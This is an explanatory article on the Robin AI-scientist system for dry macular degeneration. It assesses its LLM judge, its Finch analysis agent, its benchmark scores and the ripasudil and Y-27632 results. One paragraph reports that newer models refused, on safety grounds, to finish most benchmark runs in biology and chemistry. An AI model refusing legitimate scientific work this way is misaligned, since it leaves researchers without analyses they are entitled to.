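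But a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always chose the longer report would score 100 per cent for consistency whatever the merits of the drugs. The team also doesn't report in the preprint whether it swapped the order of the two proposals when it repeated a pair, which matters because many language models favour the option in a particular position. *Ideation Arena* (2026) reran 500 comparisons of research ideas in reverse order with 11 judges. Ten of them kept their choice between 70.6 and 92.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did so only 45.0 per cent of the time. A bias of this kind should mostly cancel out over 20 comparisons if Robin shows proposals in random order, but it would add up if Robin always shows the earlier proposal first.

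The preprint doesn't report how many experts took part in the agreement check, or whether the same experts' choices had shaped the judge's prompt. If so, the agreement figure of 7.25 shows that Gemini captured the views of a particular group, and other eye specialists might agree with it less. A fairer test would use new experts and drugs that Gemini had not seen. Ghareeb and colleagues list closer alignment with human scientific judgement as future work.

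### What other studies of LLM judges found

Several studies from 2026 found that LLM judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. For *IdeaScientist*, two experts scored 50 research proposals, and the correlation between their scores was 0.56 (1 would be perfect agreement). The three best LLM judges' scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. In *The Alien Space of Science*, an LLM judge and individual experts chose the same research report from a pair 68 per cent of the time. This was more often than two experts typically agreed with each other, but the test had only ten pairs. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* reports 72 to 77 per cent agreement between people and LLM judges on the originality and likely impact of proposals.

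Matching a typical expert may mean little, however, if experts judge hastily. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers at first agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. The team then had them discuss their disagreements one-on-one, and kept only confident judgements with a clear gap in scores. On the 92 pairs that remained, the researchers' estimated agreement was 77 per cent, well above the best model's 60 per cent. The experts did share some judgement that the models lacked, but it became apparent only after discussion and filtering. The preprint mentions no such discussion among Robin's experts, and their 61 per cent consistency suggests that one might have helped.

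Most of this research concerns computer science, and biomedicine may be harder. *Before the Action* (2026) had experts and an LLM judge make 1,500 comparisons between hypotheses in several fields, then compared the resulting rankings. Overall the rankings were very similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Agreement was lowest in biomedical science, at 0.53, meaning the two rankings put roughly three quarters of the pairs in the same order.

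*HypoKG* (2026) used two LLM judges to score 13,200 biomedical hypotheses. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.776, but they agreed least on whether a hypothesis claimed more than its evidence supported, which is close to the first thing Robin's judge has to assess. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker support for their scores than agreement with people would be.

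### Do higher-ranked drugs work better?

None of these figures shows that a drug near the top of Robin's list is more likely to work in cells than one near the bottom. The judge would need some ability to predict experimental results for that to be true. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 15 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time, and human experts about 20 per cent.

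Those scores make Robin's task look harder than it is, since many of the questions asked for a number or a free-form answer, and choosing the better of two drugs is easier. Experts' predictions were right about 5 per cent of the time when they thought nobody could predict the outcome without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent when they thought it highly predictable. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time, however predictable they rated the outcome. If Robin's judge, Claude, is similar, a confident explanation is no reason to trust one of its choices more than another, but an expert who reads the list may know which entries are guesses.

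Robin's method of asking a model for a verdict may also make its rankings less accurate than they could be. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) tested whether models could pick out the hypothesis that scientists had pursued from several candidates. A score calculated from the model's internal numbers for each possible next word did better than asking the model to judge.

A newer model might be a better judge than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that isn't guaranteed. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both far more capable in general, yet they performed near chance in the study by Baig and colleagues. Some newer models also decline to answer questions about biology. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a collection of experiments whose results stay hidden until a model has made a prediction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused on safety grounds to finish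 most of their runs. Most of the tasks they refused were in chemistry, biology or medicine.

A direct test of Robin's ranking would compare drugs from the top and bottom of the list, using an experimenter who doesn't know which are which. If the top group increased phagocytosis more often, that would show the tournament was useful. The preprint reports no such comparison. In the first round, the team tested only the five drugs that the judge had ranked highest, so a success among them can't show whether the ranking helped or whether any five of the 30 would have done as well.

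## How does Robin analyse laboratory data, and how reliable is it?

Finch analyses the data from each round of experiments, following a scientist's written instructions. Robin bases its next proposals on Finch's findings, so a mistake in the analysis can misdirect the next round of laboratory work.

### A notebook and two tools

Finch is a language model that works in a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. It writes out what it should do next, takes one action, reads the result and reasons again. It works in a Jupyter notebook and has only two tools. It uses edit_cell to write or change a block of code and run it, and submit_answer to give its conclusion and end the run.

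To find out which drug went into each well of a plate, Finch might write code to open the file that lists them, get an error because a column has an unexpected name, look at the file and correct the code. A model that had to write the whole program in one go couldn't correct such an error.

The notebook runs in a Docker container, an isolated software environment. FutureHouse includes common biology packages for Python, R and Bash, and Finch can install others. The container keeps the software the same from run to run, but the model can still make different choices.

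According to FutureHouse's public *Finch* code repository, users can run the agent with language models from many companies. In the preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues name the models that wrote and ranked Robin's proposals but not the one Finch used, so it is hard to judge Finch's work on dry AMD from any particular model's test scores.

The finished notebook contains all of Finch's code, so a scientist can check how it got its answer. The code is worth checking even when the answer looks fine. *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), by Phylo, which makes a competing agent, points out that bad software usually crashes, while a bad biological analysis can still produce a clean plot and a convincing list of genes.

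### From cells to a result

In the phagocytosis test, people gave RPE cells a drug and, an hour later, beads that glow only in acid. The beads light up after a cell has swallowed them and moved them into its acidic digestive compartment. Three hours later, the team passed the cells through a flow cytometer and recorded at least 4,000 events per well. An event is anything that crosses the laser, including dead cells and fragments, so Finch has to clean up the data before it can compare drugs:

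1. **Remove debris.** The way a particle scatters light depends on its size and internal structure. Finch groups events with similar scatter and keeps the group most likely to be cells.
2. **Keep single cells.** Two cells stuck together would look like one very bright cell. They take longer to cross the laser, so Finch can recognise them by the shape of the signal.
3. **Exclude dead cells.** A dye called DAPI gets into cells with damaged membranes and makes them glow in a different colour from the beads.
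4. **Measure fluorescence.** Finch calculates the average bead signal of the remaining cells in each well.
5. **Correct for plate differences.** The published instructions cover three plates of 96 wells. If one plate is brighter overall, Finch adjusts its readings using the control wells, whose cells received only DMSO, the solvent that carries the drugs.
6. **Compare each drug with the control.** Finch uses Dunnett's test, a statistical test for several treatments that share one control group.

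For each drug, Dunnett's test starts from the quantity

t = (m_drug − m_control) / (s × √(1/n_drug + 1/n_control))

Here m is the average brightness of a group of wells, n is the number of wells in it, and s measures how much wells with the same treatment differ from each other. A large t means the drug's wells are much brighter than the control wells, given how much wells vary anyway.

The test then needs a threshold for statistical significance. If Finch tested five useless drugs separately, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, and the comparisons were independent, the risk of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With ten drugs, the number in the second round, it would be about 40 per cent. Dunnett's test uses a stricter threshold to keep the risk across all the drugs together at 5 per cent. It also accounts for the shared control, because control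 wells that happen to be dim make every drug look better at once.

The test has to treat each well as one measurement. If Finch counted every cell separately, the thousands of readings would make trivial differences look significant. The test also compares drugs only with the control, so it can't establish that one drug is better than another. Ripasudil and Y-27632 could both differ clearly from the control without differing significantly from each other.

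### Why the cut-offs change the answer

The first three steps are called gating. The analyst draws a boundary, or gate, on a plot of the events and discards everything outside it. Cells and debris usually form clusters that overlap at the edges, so no single boundary is correct.

In an example with invented numbers, healthy cells have an average brightness of 100 in the control wells and 180 in the drug-treated wells, so the true fold change is 1.8. The drug also kills some cells, which break up into dim fragments with a brightness of 10. A loose gate includes such fragments, which make up 20 per cent of the events in the control wells and 50 per cent in the treated ones. The averages are then 82 and 95, and the fold change is only 1.16, so a drug that nearly doubles phagocytosis appears to do very little.

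Background light also affects the fold change. If all the cells had a glow of 50 that didn't come from the beads, the same two groups would measure 150 and 230, a fold change of 1.53. The human scientist who re-analysed Robin's data used wells without beads to subtract the background, but Finch didn't subtract it. Ghareeb and colleagues report that the background was minimal, so subtracting it should have made little difference here.

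Human experts also disagree about gates. For *Harmonization and qualification of intracellular cytokine staining* (2022), eight laboratories analysed flow cytometry data on immune cells. They applied their gates in very different orders, which changed the results. Laboratories that used the same order still got different results if they put the boundaries in different places. The results were much closer when laboratories used the same order and boundaries.

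Software can help because it applies the same rules to every sample. *Standardizing Flow Cytometry Immunophenotyping Analysis from the Human ImmunoPhenotyping Consortium* (2016) compared nine laboratories and found that results varied less when one central team did all the gating, and that automated methods performed as well as that team. But those methods were purpose-built algorithms. Finch uses a similar algorithm to remove debris, but it chooses the boundaries of later gates by looking at scatter plots, much as a person would.

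Finch also used cut-offs in the RNA sequencing experiment, counting a gene as changed only if its activity had more than doubled or fallen by more than half, with an adjusted p-value below 0.05. A gene whose activity rose 1.9-fold would not count, however strong the evidence for the rise.

### How much does the prompt decide?

According to the preprint, a scientist uploads the data and asks for an analysis such as "flow cytometry". The example prompt at the end of the preprint is much more detailed. It is about 250 words long and covers nearly every step:

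| Part of the analysis | What the prompt specifies | What Finch has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | The software package to use, and a file that matches wells to drugs | The code |
| Gating | The control well on which to set the gates, what to remove, and two other wells on which to check the result | Where to put each boundary |
| Plate differences | Correction using the DMSO control | Whether the plates differ enough to need it |
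| Statistics | Dunnett's test against the DMSO control (recommended) | The calculation |
| Final plot | A bar chart with standard errors, and asterisks for significant increases | The code |

The prompt also includes instructions to make sure that the gate for single cells isn't too strict and to process all the files before stopping. The last instruction was presumably added because Finch had stopped early in some runs.

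Finch's prompt recommends drawing the gates as polygons, but Ghareeb and colleagues report that Finch generally removed debris with a clustering package for R, which the prompt doesn't mention. So Finch can choose a method for itself, at least for a single step.

The person who wrote the prompt had already made most of the scientific decisions, although a laboratory head might give a new technician similar instructions, and turning them into working code still takes skill. Rodriques and colleagues state that Robin generated all the data analyses "autonomously", which fairly describes the code and calculations but not the choice of method. Ghareeb and colleagues are more candid and describe Finch as "heavily reliant on prompt engineering by domain experts" for reliable results. They would like future versions to write their own prompts for each type of data.

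The team also says it "thoroughly explored" different prompts, but doesn't report how many it tried or on which data. If people refined the prompt on the dry AMD data until Finch's results looked right, Finch's agreement with a human analyst on the same data would be less impressive. A better test would be to finalise the prompt and then use it on a new experiment.

### Ten runs instead of one

A language model generates text partly at random, so two runs with the same data and prompt can differ. If one run of Finch places the first gate slightly further to the left, all its later numbers change.

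*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) shows how large such differences can be. For each of three datasets, many AI agents with different models and prompts independently tested the same hypothesis, and they often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported it. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which discusses the experiment, the results varied about as much as those of human teams in similar studies, and the choice of model affected the conclusions even among runs with sound methods. Discarding the faulty runs would therefore not remove the disagreement.

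Robin can launch ten runs of Finch on the same data and combine their findings. For the RNA sequencing experiment, the team used eight runs and reported how often the runs identified the same genes. The leading genes came up in more than half of them.

Such a vote works well if each run is usually right and the runs make different mistakes. If nine independent runs each have a 70 per cent chance of classifying a gene correctly, the majority will be right 90 per cent of the time. But if each run has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right 27 per cent of the time, which is worse than using a single run.

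FutureHouse had already tested voting on BixBench, its own set of data-analysis questions. Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) report in *Announcing BixBench* that a majority vote over ten runs didn't improve scores on multiple-choice questions. The models did little better than guessing, so the vote had little signal to strengthen. Voting helps a stronger agent a little. Mirror Physics, a company, reports in *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* that voting over five runs raised its agent's score on 50 corrected BixBench questions from 89.2 to 92.0 per cent.

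On three of those questions, however, all five runs gave the same answer and the benchmark marked it wrong. Two concerned how strongly cancer cells depend on particular genes. In the dataset, a more negative score means greater dependence, but the question setters had assumed the reverse. The company argues, reasonably, that its agent's reading was valid. Even so, agreement among the runs did not show that the agent had interpreted the questions as intended.

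Runs of the same model also tend to share habits. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents built on two of Anthropic's models analysed the same stock market data. To measure how efficient the market was, all 50 agents based on Claude Opus chose one type of statistic, while 87 per cent of the 100 based on Claude Sonnet chose another. Ten runs of either model alone would have suggested a consensus on method that didn't exist. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends doing many runs and using models from at least two providers.

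All of Finch's runs also share a prompt and a set of measurements. If the prompt names a bad control well, every run will use it to set its gates. If a drug glows in the same colour as the beads, every run will count its glow as phagocytosis. Problems in the laboratory can be larger than any in the analysis. *Standardizing a human TBMNK cell assay across instrument platforms*, a 2026 comparison of flow cytometry at 21 sites, found that differences in how people prepared the samples were the main source of variation.

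It is also unclear how much Robin relied on consensus for the drug tests. The flow cytometry plots in the preprint come from one "representative" run, and Ghareeb and colleagues don't explain how they would combine fold changes from several runs. The method could matter a lot. If nine runs gave a fold change of 1.8 and one gave 10, the mean would be 2.6 but the median would be 1.8.

For each experiment, the team did an independent human analysis, which is a stronger check than more runs of Finch. In the preprint, the human analyses supported Finch's results for the first round of drugs and for RNA sequencing, but put ripasudil's effect at 1.75-fold, compared with Finch's 7.5-fold. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that the *Nature* version gives Finch's figure as 1.89. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026)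 reports that human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions.

### Finch's test results

BixBench is the main test of Finch that predates the Robin project. FutureHouse released it in March 2025 with the company ScienceMachine, and used Finch to produce the published runs. They collected 53 analyses from working bioinformaticians. Each analysis included a research question, the data and the expert's code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted questions about each analysis, and experts approved, edited or rejected them, leaving 296 questions.

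The agent performed poorly. When it had to write its own answers, it got 17 per cent right with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model and 9 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On multiple-choice questions it scored slightly above chance, but below chance when it was allowed to decline to answer, because it declined so often.

Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues also noticed that the models seemed confused by their own plots, and scores rose moderately when the team told the agent not to make any. This is a little worrying for Robin, because Finch sets some of its gates by looking at plots. But Robin came two months later and may have used a better model, and its prompt was much more detailed than an open-ended question.

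The *Nature* paper includes tests of Robin's separate agents. In a commentary republished by Stuff, a computing dean at RMIT University writes that the literature agents did better than general-purpose language models. Finch, which was tested on questions about statistics and bioinformatics, did less well and relied heavily on prompts written by people.

### How good are newer agents?

Edison Scientific has since replaced Finch with Edison Analysis, which also works in a notebook. The company's *Introducing Edison Analysis* reports a score of 46 per cent on BixBench. On a selection of the BixBench analyses, the new agent nearly matched a panel of human experts on average and beat them on two.

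That a score of 46 per cent could be close to expert level suggests that something was wrong with the questions. Phylo looked into this and found that some were ambiguous and others had incorrect reference answers. In some cases, the expert's code had applied a statistical method to data that somebody had already adjusted, although the method needs raw counts. Phylo selected 50 questions, corrected them with the help of experts and tested four agents again. The percentages of correct answers rose sharply:

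| Agent | All of BixBench | 50 corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab (Phylo) | 52.2 | 88.7 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4 | 78.0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5 | 65.3 |
| OpenAI's agent kit with GPT-5.2 | 38.5 | 61.3 |

Phylo chose and corrected the questions on which its own product came first, so the ranking deserves some caution. But other agents soon did as well or better. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, a preprint from April 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 got 49 of the 50 right when it had web access and a library of written instructions for scientific tasks. Its one error involved the same disagreement over gene dependence scores that had led to an error by Mirror Physics' agent.

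Scores on the full BixBench have risen too, though they are hard to compare. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* lists it at 75.1 per cent. The tracking site LLM Stats lists GPT-5.5 at 80.5 per cent on its *BixBench* page. But The Decoder also lists GPT-5.2 at 69.8 per cent, far above the 38.5 per cent that Phylo measured with the same model. Mirror Physics complains that people often don't specify whether they used the multiple-choice or the written version, and a difference in version may explain part of the gap.

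Edison's newest test is much harder. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies, averaging 67 gigabytes each, and asked them to reproduce 138 results, such as tables of gene activity. A result counted as correct if it was close enough to the published one to have the same biological meaning. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48 per cent. By late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 52.3 per cent, at an average cost of $59 per study, according to Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026).

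The agents did worst on very large datasets, averaging 10 per cent on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data, compared with 37 per cent on those with less than 50. They also scored lowest on results that took at least three steps to reach, possibly because early errors carry through to later steps. Finch had an easier job in the RNA sequencing experiment because a person had already matched the raw readings to the human genome. BixBench3 doesn't list flow cytometry among its data types, so its scores are little evidence of how well today's agents set gates.

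As with Robin, people chose the methods in BixBench3. The prompts name the tools, settings and comparisons to use, because an agent that picked a different but valid method could get a different result and lose marks. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore doesn't measure whether agents can decide which analyses are worth doing.

Phylo has tried to measure those decisions by grading each step of an analysis instead of only the final answer. On its first 15 tasks, senior scientists from drug companies scored 68.5, Biomni Lab 65.0, Edison Analysis 52.7 and junior scientists 48.5. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* described a test that takes another approach. Its 129 problems come with little guidance and use simulated data that may contain errors. Each requires 3 to 13 statistical decisions that build on one another. An agent that did well on such problems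 might rely far less on an expert's prompt than Finch did.

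## What did the laboratory experiments find?

In the preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues report two rounds of drug tests and an RNA sequencing experiment, all on one line of human RPE cells. Y-27632 did best in the first round and ripasudil in the second. Finch's first analysis put the increase in phagocytosis with ripasudil at 7.5-fold, but the later figures are all below twofold. In the *Nature* version, they also report an effect for KL001, the compound that acts on the cell's daily clock, and add tests in primary cells, which come more directly from human donors.

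### The phagocytosis test

The team chose ARPE-19, one of the two kinds of cell that Robin had suggested. They put 10,000 cells in each well of a 96-well plate, let them grow until they covered the bottom, and then left them for another seven days. By then the cells had formed a single layer and begun to look like RPE in the eye, with a cobblestone pattern and grains of pigment.

The team then treated the cells with a drug for an hour, or with DMSO alone in the control wells. They added about 10 micrograms of beads and left the cells at body temperature for three more hours. The protocol has no washing step before the beads were added, so the cells were in contact with the drug for about four hours. The team then used an enzyme solution to loosen the cells from the plastic and ran them through the flow cytometer.

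The "beads" are particles of *E. coli* bacteria that carry a dye called pHrodo, which makes them glow in acid. Particles merely stuck to the outside of a cell stay almost dark, which helps avoid the common error of counting them as swallowed. But a drug could also brighten the cells by making their digestive compartments more acidic, even if they swallowed nothing extra. The test also ends too early to show whether the cells digest what they took in, which RPE cells also have to do in the eye.

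The result for each well is an average, so it doesn't show how many cells responded. If untreated cells have a brightness of 100, a drug could produce an average of 175 by raising every cell to 175, or by raising 20 per cent of the cells to 475 and leaving the rest unchanged. For Y-27632, the preprint includes a histogram of the cells' brightness, which lets readers check whether most cells responded.

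### Round one

The team tested each drug at one concentration, the highest they found that other laboratories had used in cell culture. The table gives the concentrations for the round-one candidates, and for ripasudil and KL001. Micromolar (µM) measures the number of molecules per litre, and 1,000 µM equal 1 millimolar (mM).

| Drug | Concentration | Subject of the study cited for it |
|---|---|---|
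| Exendin-4 | 1 µM | Human RPE cells under chemical stress |
| Fingolimod | 1 µM | Immune cells |
| MFGE8 | 2.5 µg/ml | Serum eye drops for damaged corneas |
| Y-27632 | 20 µM | Cells from the edge of the cornea |
| AICAR with TUDCA | 1 mM with 100 µM | RPE cells (AICAR), injured intestine (TUDCA) |
| Ripasudil | 100 µM | Glaucoma caused by a viral eye inflammation |
| KL001 | 50 µM | Compounds that act on the cell's clock |

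Using the highest dose makes sense in a first screen, since too low a dose would make a useful drug look ineffective. But a dose that suits one kind of cell may be too weak or too strong for another, and only the doses for exendin-4 and AICAR came from studies of RPE cells.

A few other entries in the preprint's list look like mistakes. Siponimod appears at 10 mM, which is 10,000 times the concentration of fingolimod, although both drugs act on the same family of receptors. Resveratrol, a compound found in red wine, appears at 16 mM. Misprints wouldn't affect the results, but if the team really used these doses, a bad result for either drug would be very weak evidence about that drug.

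Y-27632 performed best in round one. The preprint's text doesn't quantify its effect, but *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that in the *Nature* version it nearly doubled phagocytosis, and that a human analysis of the data gave the same result. The result was fairly predictable, because Robin had found a paper reporting the same effect in RPE cells from human donors. Round one mostly established that the effect also appears in ARPE-19 cells with this kind of particle.

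Robin proposed MFGE8 as a candidate, but a supplementary figure in the preprint labels it as the positive control, a treatment that experimenters expect to work and include to check that the test can detect an effect. Including a positive control is good practice, but it means that the team already expected one of the five candidates to increase phagocytosis.

### Five candidates or ten?

FutureHouse's accounts differ on how many drugs it tested in this round. The preprint says the team selected the top five candidates, and names them, but the announcement by Rodriques and colleagues says they tested ten molecules and found Y-27632 among them.

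The list of concentrations has 21 compounds, which make 20 treatments because the team used AICAR and TUDCA together. Ten treatments in each of two rounds would account for all 20, while five in round one and ten in round two would leave at least five that the text never mentions. The announcement's figure therefore fits the list better, and perhaps the preprint names only the five highest-ranked of ten. But this is a guess from the arithmetic, and neither account explains the difference.

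One hit among five tested drugs is more impressive than one among ten. If the team tested ten, some ranked below the top five, and their results would give a first hint of whether higher-ranked drugs work better.

### What Y-27632 does to the cell's genes

After round one, Robin suggested RNA sequencing to find out which genes become more or less active when Y-27632 blocks ROCK. The team repeated the phagocytosis experiment with Y-27632, in larger wells, and sequenced RNA from 12 samples. Finch compared six of these, some treated with Y-27632 and the others untreated. Both groups had gone through phagocytosis, according to the caption of the preprint's plot.

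The gene that the team singled out was ABCA1. Its activity roughly tripled, with an adjusted p-value of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸³. The adjustment allows for the thousands of genes that Finch tests at once. For each gene, the software calculates

z = log₂(fold change) / standard error

A threefold rise corresponds to a log₂(fold change) of about 1.58. A p-value as small as this one requires a z above 19, so the standard error must have been about 0.08 or less. Random variation between the samples can't realistically explain the rise.

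The samples came from one experiment, and wells that the same people prepare from the same batch of cells tend to resemble each other closely. The tiny p-value means that the treated wells differed consistently from the untreated ones, but it doesn't show whether ABCA1 would also triple in another batch, in another laboratory or in cells from another person.

ABCA1 is the gene for a pump in the cell's outer membrane that passes cholesterol and other fats to carrier proteins outside the cell. RPE cells need this pump because the photoreceptor tips they digest are rich in fat, and fatty deposits beneath the retina are the hallmark of dry AMD. A drug that made RPE cells take in more waste and also export more fat would be attractive for treating dry AMD.

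Ghareeb and colleagues link ABCA1 to the disease in two further ways. It belongs to the same family of pumps as ABCA4, which other researchers have treated as a target in macular degeneration. It also loads carriers including ApoE, which others have suggested as a target in dry AMD. The first link is weak support, since related pumps can move different substances. Clinical Laboratory International describes ABCA1 as already linked to susceptibility to macular degeneration. This makes the finding more relevant to the disease, but it also means that the abstract's phrase "possible novel target" slightly overstates ABCA1's novelty.

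### Does ABCA1 cause the increase?

The experiment can't show how the extra ABCA1 is related to the increase in phagocytosis. The ABCA1 might help the cell swallow more. The cell might instead swallow more because its actin has loosened, and then make more ABCA1 to cope with the load. Or blocking ROCK might cause both changes separately. Any of these would produce the same threefold rise. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that further work must establish whether the gene changes are specific to Y-27632 or would follow anything that greatly increases phagocytosis.

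Giving cells Y-27632 without particles would test whether swallowing triggers the rise in ABCA1, since the cells would have nothing to swallow. Blocking the ABCA1 gene would test whether the drug needs the pump to increase swallowing. The 12 samples might already include cells that got the drug without particles, but the preprint reports only the comparison between Y-27632 and untreated cells.

More RNA also doesn't necessarily mean that the cells pumped out more cholesterol. It usually leads to more protein, but the preprint reports no measurement of the pump itself or of how much cholesterol left the cells.

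Finch also checked which biological processes the genes whose activity had changed belong to. It found an unusually large number involved in organising actin, in signalling by small proteins that act as switches, and in autophagy, the process by which a cell digests its own worn-out parts. Ghareeb and colleagues therefore suggest that Y-27632 speeds up swallowing through the actin skeleton, then helps the cell clear what it has swallowed by changing the activity of autophagy genes. The effect on actin fits what biologists already knew about ROCK, but the effect on clearance is speculative, because a change in autophagy genes doesn't by itself mean more autophagy, and the phagocytosis test doesn't measure clearance.

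### A mismatch in the abstract

According to the preprint's abstract, Robin proposed the RNA sequencing to explain how ripasudil increases phagocytosis. The *Nature* abstract, as quoted by Marginal Revolution, has the same wording about ripasudil. But the cells in that experiment received Y-27632, not ripasudil.

Judging by the preprint, nobody had yet looked at which genes ripasudil affects. Ripasudil may well raise ABCA1 too, since it blocks the same enzyme. The team may have repeated the sequencing with ripasudil for the *Nature* version, but FutureHouse's update doesn't mention it.

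Accounts of the order of events also differ. Tran writes that Robin built on the sequencing result when it suggested the second set of drugs. Rodriques and colleagues say that Robin used data from the first round of drug tests, and the preprint says that Robin proposed the second set in addition to suggesting the sequencing. If FutureHouse's version is right, ABCA1 played no part in finding ripasudil. Robin took the sensible but small step from one ROCK inhibitor that worked to another that doctors already use.

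### Round two and the shrinking number

The team tested ten drugs from the second set, and ripasudil came out on top. The size of its effect depends on who did the analysis and which version of the paper reports it:

| Drug | Preprint, Finch | Preprint, human | *Nature* version, Finch | *Nature* version, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-27632, round one | No figure in the text | No figure in the text | Nearly 2 | Nearly 2 |
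| Ripasudil, round two | 7.5 | 1.75 | 1.89 | 1.75 |

The *Nature* figures come from *Put the Lab in the Loop*, and Clinical Laboratory International quotes the paper's sentence giving the figure of 1.89. All these figures are fold changes compared with cells that received only DMSO, so 7.5 is an increase of 650 per cent, 1.75 is an increase of 75 per cent, and 1.89 is an increase of 89 per cent.

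The preprint gives both figures for ripasudil in the same sentence, with the human figure in brackets. Ghareeb and colleagues don't comment on the gap there, although one figure is more than four times the other. The larger figure spread more widely. For example, BGR's *This AI System Found A Potential Cure For Blindness* reported that ripasudil raised phagocytosis 7.5-fold.

Neither the announcements from FutureHouse and Edison nor the two articles that report the new number explain why Finch's figure fell to 1.89. The human figure is 1.75 in both versions, which suggests that the measurements stayed the same and that the team replaced Finch's analysis. The replacement could reflect a different run, a new prompt or a corrected error.

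Background light can't explain the original gap. Only the human analyst subtracted it, and subtracting it makes a fold change larger, but the human analyst's figure is the lower of the two.

A sensible number for ripasudil is therefore between 1.75 and 1.89, which is still a clear effect. Y-27632 and ripasudil both increased phagocytosis despite being chemically quite different, which makes it more likely that they did so by blocking ROCK and not through an unrelated side effect.

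### Is ripasudil better than Y-27632?

Ghareeb and colleagues write in the preprint that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, and they treat this as a sign that Robin can improve its proposals from one round to the next. That inference is hard to accept because the team tested ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632 (100 µM versus 20 µM).

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the two drugs are equally good and that each blocks half of the cell's ROCK at 10 µM. In the simplest model of how a drug binds its target, the share of the enzyme that it blocks at concentration c is

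share blocked = c / (c + 10)

The share is 20/30, or 67 per cent, at 20 µM and 100/110, or 91 per cent, at 100 µM. The drug tested at the higher dose would look better even though the two are equally strong. The real drugs differ in strength, so the true shares would be different, but testing each drug at only one dose can't show whether a stronger result comes from a better drug or a bigger dose.

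The preprint acknowledges that a definitive comparison would require other doses and longer incubation, but its discussion section less carefully calls ripasudil the "most potent" enhancer among the compounds tested. In pharmacology, a potent drug is one that works at a low dose. Measuring potency requires testing a range of doses to see where the effect begins, which the team didn't do in the preprint.

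The smaller figure in the *Nature* version weakens the comparison further, because 1.89-fold is no higher than the "nearly 2x" reported for Y-27632 in round one. A 7.5-fold effect would have put ripasudil far ahead whatever the doses. Clinical Laboratory International still says that ripasudil did better than the earlier candidate. That can be true, because the preprint's plot for round two compares the two drugs directly, and Y-27632 may have done less well in that round than in the first. If so, the result for Y-27632 varied between experiments by about as much as the two drugs differed.

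The experiments don't show that Robin's second round found a stronger drug than its first. That doesn't make ripasudil a worse candidate, and it was also the more practical choice.

### KL001 and the cell's clock

The biggest addition in the *Nature* version is a positive result for KL001. The preprint lists the compound, at 50 µM, but gives no result for it. The *Nature* abstract, published a year later, lists KL001 and ripasudil as two compounds with "confirmed in vitro efficacy", meaning they worked in cells in a dish. It's unclear whether the team reconsidered its old data or ran new tests.

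The team also made its claims about the drugs more modest, changing "a novel treatment" for dry AMD in the preprint's abstract to "promising therapeutic candidates" in the *Nature* abstract. The second description fits the evidence much better.

According to Rodriques and colleagues, Robin proposed that KL001 increases phagocytosis by changing the cells' circadian rhythm, their internal cycle of about 24 hours. The cycle depends on proteins that build up, switch off their own genes and then break down, which lets the genes switch on again. KL001 slows the breakdown of some of these proteins, the cryptochromes.

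Tan, Germer and colleagues, who study how RPE cells manage their waste, describe the phagocytosis of photoreceptor tips as circadian. Photoreceptors shed many of their tips at around the same time each day, and the RPE has to clear them. So a drug that acts on the circadian clock could plausibly make RPE cells behave as they do when phagocytosis peaks.

It is harder to see how this would work in the preprint's version of the test, because four hours is short compared with a 24-hour cycle. Cells in a dish also have no day and night to keep them in step, so their clocks drift apart unless someone synchronises them. A drug that moved every clock forward by a few hours would push some cells towards peak phagocytosis and others away from it, and the average might hardly change. To raise the average, KL001 would have to increase phagocytosis at every point in the cycle or act by a route unrelated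 to the clock, which is a real possibility at 50 µM.

One way to test the clock explanation would be to remove the cryptochromes from the cells and see whether KL001 still works. If it did, the explanation would be wrong. FutureHouse's update and the notice by Ghareeb and colleagues on Edison's website don't mention such an experiment, and both describe the mechanism as Robin's proposal. Neither gives a fold change for KL001, so they don't show how it compares with the ROCK inhibitors. *Put the Lab in the Loop* says that two of the drugs worked, and describes only Y-27632 and ripasudil.

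If the clock explanation holds up, it would be the more original of the two ideas, but KL001 is much further from being used in patients than ripasudil.

### How much like an eye is a dish of ARPE-19 cells?

Robin had suggested feeding the cells photoreceptor outer segments, whose tips RPE cells swallow in the eye. The team used pHrodo particles instead because they were available. This substitution makes the result harder to apply to the eye.

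RPE cells recognise outer segments through particular receptors. One of them, MerTK, triggers the swallowing, and people who inherit two faulty copies of its gene lose their sight. Bacterial particles can enter by other routes, so a drug might improve one kind of uptake and have little effect on the other. This is less likely to be a problem for ROCK inhibitors than for most drugs, because a cell has to rearrange its actin to swallow any large particle, but the size of the effect could still be quite different for outer segments and bacterial particles.

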